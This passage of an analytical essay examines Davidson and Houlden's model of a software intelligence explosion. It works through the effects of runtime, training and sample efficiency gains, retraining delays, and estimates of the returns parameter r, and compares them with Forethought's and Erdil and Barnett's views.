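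These are years of overall progress, half of which came from software, so making three years of progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software gains. For comparison, they count three years from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. They also use researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that six years of progress might turn 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed, all much more capable than the best human expert.

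The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the formula for doubling times, with the other inputs kept at their central values. A year of overall progress counts as eight software doublings, because software doubles every three months and supplies half the progress.

| Inputs | Fastest software progress, compared with recent years | Overall progress in the first year | Most the ceiling allows |
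|---|---|---|---|
| All central values | 11 times | 4.4 years | 11 years |
| Ceiling at 6 years | 9 times | 3.4 years | 6 years |
| Ceiling at 16 years | 12 times | 5.2 years | 16 years |
| Initial speed-up of 2 | 3 times | 1.1 years | 11 years |
| Initial speed-up of 32 | 43 times | 6.7 years | 11 years |
| r starts at 0.4 | 8 times | 1.0 years | 11 years |
| r starts at 3.6 | 7,000 times | about 11 years | 11 years |

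Raising the ceiling from 6 to 16 years nearly triples how far software can eventually go, but increases the first year's progress by only about half. The initial speed-up and r affect the pace much more. An error of one order of magnitude in the headroom, such as the possible double counting at the low end of the range, would change the first year's progress by only about 0.2 years.

Size and pace aren't fully separate. A nearer ceiling makes r fall sooner, which slows progress a little from the start, and software may take a very long time to approach a distant ceiling. With all inputs at their central values, software makes less than 7 of the possible 11 years of progress in the first four years. The ceiling matters most for the extreme outcomes, since making ten years of progress in one year requires a ceiling at least ten years of progress away, as well as a high r or a large initial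 speed-up.

The formula stops making sense in the last row. At its fastest, software would double every 19 minutes, and no laboratory could train and test a new model in that time.

### A hundredfold gain in runtime efficiency

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips and all its researchers are AI systems. If it finds a way to do the same work equally well with a hundredth of the computation, it can run 100 copies on the chips that used to run one. Many such improvements don't require training a new model from scratch. For example, the laboratory can send easy tasks to smaller models, remove parameters that contribute little, store numbers with fewer bits, or avoid recomputing text that an agent has already read.

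In Davidson and Houlden's formulas, having 100 times as many researchers makes research only about 4 times faster (100^0.3). The exponent is low because researchers working in parallel often try the same things, and because labour is only one of the two inputs.

If the laboratory could instead make each copy think 100 times faster, research would speed up by 100^0.5, or 10 times. One fast researcher learns from each result before choosing what to try next, so the penalty for parallel work disappears. However, a model that needs less arithmetic isn't necessarily faster, because it still writes one token after another and has to wait for data from the chip's memory. A laboratory that got ten times as many copies, each ten times as fast, would speed up research about 6 times.

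The formulas also assume that labour can always make up for some of the missing experiments. With 100 times as many researchers, each has a hundredth as much compute for experiments. People interviewed for the scenario *AI 2027* thought that a tenfold cut in their compute would slow them down by 40%, which suggests that good researchers can adapt. A hundredfold cut is further from anyone's experience. If research at some point has to wait for experiments to finish, extra copies beyond that point add nothing, and the factors of 4 and 10 are too high.

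### A hundredfold gain in training compute efficiency

A laboratory can use better training efficiency to make the same model with less computation or to make a better model. If it makes the same model, a hundredfold gain cuts a 100-day training run to one day. Running the model may also take less computation. If the gain comes from a design that needs a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data, training takes a hundredth of the computation and running takes a tenth. The laboratory can then run 10 times as many copies, which speeds up research by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2.

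This ratio depends on where the gain comes from. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency usually brings a two- to fourfold gain in runtime efficiency, so a hundredfold training gain would bring a 10- to 100-fold runtime gain. If the training gain came only from cleaner text, the runtime gain could be smaller, because the same network would learn from fewer tokens but take just as much compute to run.

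If the laboratory spends its whole training budget as before, it gets a model trained with 100 times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden's exchange rate, by which one doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of copies, puts a better model and a cheaper one on the same scale. It combines two effects:

- The company can train a model with twice the effective compute. This doubles the useful output from each FLOP of running N times.
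- The model is smaller by a factor of √2 than one of the same ability would have been with the old software. This doubles runtime efficiency another half a time.

Doubling training efficiency therefore has the same effect as N + 0.5 doublings in the number of copies. The estimated total is about 1.7 from the small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from the studies of human productivity. Davidson and Houlden's figure of 2 implies that N is 1.5.

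By that conversion, a hundredfold gain in training efficiency is equivalent to running 100^2, or 10,000, times as many copies, which speeds up research by a factor of 10,000^0.3, or about 16. If the total is 1.7 instead of 2, the speed-up is about 10 times, and if it is 2.5, about 32 times. The next table compares these cases with the others, using our own arithmetic and their central exponents.

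| Hundredfold gain in | How the laboratory uses it | Worth this many times the copies | Research speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime efficiency | More copies | 100 | 4 times |
| Runtime efficiency | Faster thinking | no single figure | 10 times |
| Training compute efficiency | The same ability from a smaller network | 10 | 2 times |
| Training compute efficiency | A more capable model | 10,000 | 16 times |
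| Sample efficiency | The same ability from less data | 1 | not at all, by itself |

A hundredfold gain in training efficiency can thus help research half as much or four times as much as the same gain in runtime efficiency, depending mostly on N, which nobody has measured for AI research. Exchanging ability for copies is also questionable at the extremes. Ten thousand average researchers might never have the idea that one outstanding researcher has in a week, but the outstanding researcher might be hardly better than an average one at routine engineering.

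### Time lost to retraining

A laboratory doesn't benefit from a better training method until it has used the method to train a model. At the 1e21 FLOP/s that Davidson and Houlden assume for the company, ASARA's training run of 1e28 FLOP takes 116 days. Software that doubles every 11 days would double ten times before such a run finished. The laboratory can avoid the delay by using some of its gains to shorten the run. After a hundredfold gain in training efficiency, it could retrain ASARA in about 28 hours, or train a model with ten times ASARA's effective compute in 12 days.

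Davidson and Houlden tested this in a variant of their simulation. They assumed that whenever the pace of software progress doubles, training runs have to become half as long, which uses up one software doubling. If the pace would otherwise double after five software doublings, it takes six with retraining. The rule also softens the later slowdown, because training runs can become longer again as progress slows. The chance of three years' progress in one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it, and the chance of ten years' progress was 19% with retraining and 17% without it. They consider these differences insignificant.

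Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports a much larger effect on timing, though it too concludes that retraining would not stop progress from accelerating. If the first training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining. If the run lasts 30 days, it takes about twice as long. Unless the inputs are very extreme, the explosion lasts more than 10 months in the 100-day case and more than 7 months in the 30-day case. A theoretical analysis in the same note finds a smaller delay, but it assumes that training runs have already become very short before the explosion begins.

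The 100-day case more closely matches the situation of a company that has just spent 116 days training ASARA. Davidson and Houlden say they allowed for training time when they chose the initial speed-up, but if each of the first few models takes months to train, a year is a short time for three years of progress. Gains in runtime efficiency that need no new training run would matter most in those first months.

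### Whether runtime gains alone would accelerate

Those early runtime gains would speed up research, but they would start an accelerating loop only if r were above 1 for runtime efficiency alone. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 for r also includes the benefits of more capable models. They derived it in steps from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the research workforce.

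| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of copies | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| The scale of the hardware stays fixed | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before ASARA arrives | 1.2 |

Fixed hardware matters because researchers used to find new improvements each time they got larger machines, which they don't get in this scenario. Davidson and Houlden based the size of that deduction on image classifiers. OpenAI's study of networks matching AlexNet, which held ability constant, found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI had found 9 months, so Davidson and Houlden multiplied r by 9/16. For the final step, they assumed that r falls steadily as software approaches its effective limits,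 and that software would advance by about three of the ten remaining orders of magnitude by 2030.

In an appendix, they estimate r again using only runtime efficiency. They start from the same 1.4 and lower it to about 1, because gains in training efficiency are often larger than the matching gains in runtime efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods such as pruning and caching. They describe the result as broadly consistent with 1.2 and conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1, even without any gain in ability.

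The two estimates aren't comparable, because the runtime estimate leaves out all three of the final deductions. The first two multiply r by 3/4 to account for experiments and by 9/16 to account for the scale of the hardware. By our arithmetic, they reduce a range of 1 to 2 to about 0.4 to 0.8. If returns also worsen by 30% before ASARA arrives, as in the main estimate, the range falls to about 0.3 to 0.6. At r = 0.6, progress slows down, with each doubling taking 15% longer than the one before.

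The deductions may be too large for some runtime methods. Researchers can test a better cache on one finished model, so the growth in experimental compute probably mattered less for caching than for new architectures. But even an r at the top of the range would fall below 1 if it lost more than half its value. Epoch AI's estimates of r for runtime efficiency in older fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for Boolean satisfiability (a standard problem in logic) and 3.5 for general problem solvers. Only the estimate for general problem solvers would stay above 1 after the two proportional deductions.

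So the case for acceleration rests largely on training gains that make AI researchers more capable. It is also sensitive to N, the number of doublings of copies that one doubling of training efficiency is worth. The small experiments suggest an N of 1.7, and the same adjustments then give an r of about 1.0. Human productivity studies suggest an N of 2.5, which gives an r of about 1.5. Whether progress accelerates could therefore depend on which estimate of N is closer to the truth.

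Forethought raises a similar concern about advances that work better when developers train with more compute and data. If algorithms would have improved half as fast with training compute held constant, r would be half as large, which Forethought says could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. Halving 1.2 would give 0.6, but that would count some of the problem twice, because the factor of 9/16 already covers much of it. Replacing 9/16 with a half gives about 1.05, just above the threshold. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past improvements grew with scale, which makes it a serious possibility that algorithms would have improved much more slowly without growing compute.

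*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence, and argues that existing estimates of the returns to R&D use flawed data and models. This criticism seems fair for r, because its central value comes from adjusting a computer vision measurement five times, and at least two of those adjustments are not based on measurements.

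### A hundredfold gain in sample efficiency

If a laboratory could train the same model on a hundredth of the data with the same computation, it could not run more copies of the model or run each copy faster. It might even end up with fewer copies if it saved data by making its network 100 times larger, because each token would then take about 100 times as much computation to produce.

Better sample efficiency lets the laboratory teach AI systems skills for which few examples exist. Forethought describes 1,000 people in one occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras, which would yield 300 years of experience in four months. If an AI system needed all 300 years to learn the job, a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency would cut the recording to little more than a day. Sample efficiency makes a larger difference for a job that only one person in the world does, because no company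 can collect 300 years of experience of it by hiring more people.

AI research includes skills of this kind. AI systems can learn from a great deal of code, but from much less material that shows good research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth testing. Better sample efficiency could therefore raise r or the initial speed-up by making AI systems better researchers. The size of the effect would depend on how much of AI's weakness at research is due to a lack of data.

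### Who would invent the efficient learner

Forethought expects automated researchers to end the shortage of data by inventing a more sample-efficient algorithm. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel reports that AI companies have the same plan. He asks whether systems without human sample efficiency can solve the research problems they must solve to learn like humans, but leaves his own answer for a later essay.

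Learning algorithms transfer to new tasks much better than the networks they produce. This is Forethought's reply, and a good one, to the objection that an algorithm developed on computer tasks might fail in the real world. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess is useless at Go. Developers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped how humans learn long before anyone did physics, yet people can learn physics. A company could also check whether an algorithm transfers by developing it on one set of tasks and testing it on very different ones.

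Patel's question concerns an earlier stage, when the efficient algorithm doesn't exist yet. Forethought accepts that the first AI systems to match human researchers will probably need much more data than people do. They would make up for it with numbers, speed and a huge amount of human writing about current methods. But that writing becomes less useful once they invent something as new as the Transformer was. Models learned about the Transformer from millions of explanations, discussions and programs. Its successor would at first have only a few papers written by AI, which would not be enough for systems that still need so much data to learn. Forethought calls this problem the "paradigm tax" and expects companies to deal with it by generating practice material or improving how models learn.

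A second difficulty is data quality. Paid experts can raise it only towards the best that people can do. To go further, AI systems have to construct better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or by attempting problems whose answers they can check. Forethought thinks this will be possible but harder. It would also use some of the laboratory's fixed stock of compute, leaving less for running AI researchers and experiments.

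Forethought argues that neither difficulty would prevent acceleration if it lengthens every step by the same proportion. Suppose AI would have taken four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every step takes 50% longer, the two periods become 6 months and 1.5 months, and the second is still much shorter than the first. In the formulas, this changes the constant but not r. Forethought would be surprised if such difficulties more than doubled the length of the explosion.

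The argument works only if the handicap is constant, because a handicap that grows with each step lowers r. At the central values, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last, so a handicap that added about another 3.5% to each successive doubling time would cancel the acceleration. The handicap could grow if each new paradigm takes AI further from anything people have written about. It could also shrink, since Forethought expects it to disappear once AI systems learn new ideas efficiently.

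A commenter on the essay raises a doubt similar to Patel's. The commenter argues that research fields keep changing, so researchers have to learn good taste from a small number of recent results. If taste is essential, accelerating progress might be difficult or impossible before AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency. Forethought's essay already partly answers this. When AI alone first matches human researchers alone, people would in practice still do the parts of the work where data is scarce. Without people, the AI systems would have to rely on constant checking, testing and very long reasoning. This would slow them down, but they might still match people overall.

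That answer describes a weaker system than ASARA, which by definition replaces every human researcher. Davidson and Houlden's simulation therefore starts after the point where Patel's doubt applies. If poor sample efficiency prevents AI from replacing the last human researchers, ASARA arrives later and the simulated period starts later, but the simulation's results do not change. Forethought says that data bottlenecks could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

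AI systems with poor sample efficiency might still be able to find a more sample-efficient algorithm. Sample efficiency is easy to score, since a laboratory can give two algorithms the same small dataset and compare the results. Small tests like this take little computation, so thousands of AI systems could try variations without much research taste. This search seems well suited to combining and improving known methods. It is less clear that it would find a different kind of algorithm, because a promising new method may perform badly until somebody works out how to use it, and somebody has to decide to keep working on it until then. Forethought is also unsure how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far, so there is no established trend to extrapolate.

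### One order of magnitude or several

According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several, because they estimate that the ceiling is at least 6 orders of magnitude away and that r is more likely than not to start above 1.

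In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI will contribute more to growth by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy than by automating research, according to the summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*. They could be right even if software improved by many orders of magnitude, so their argument doesn't settle how long an explosion would last.

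Erdil and Barnett's view is closer to Davidson and Houlden's than the totals suggest. With Davidson and Houlden's central values, r falls below 1 after about 15 software doublings, or roughly two orders of magnitude in training efficiency. The rest of the progress in that case happens while the explosion is slowing down. At the bottom of their range for r, the first year brings eight software doublings, or a little over one order of magnitude in training efficiency, and each further doubling takes months. Erdil and Barnett's view therefore resembles an outcome that Davidson and Houlden include but consider unlikely.

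A laboratory could tell these cases apart fairly early by timing its own progress on fixed hardware. A tenfold gain in training efficiency corresponds to nearly seven software doublings. If the first doubling takes 11 days and r starts at 1.2, the seventh takes about 10 days and the laboratory reaches it in under three months. If r starts at 0.4, the seventh doubling takes about 80 days.
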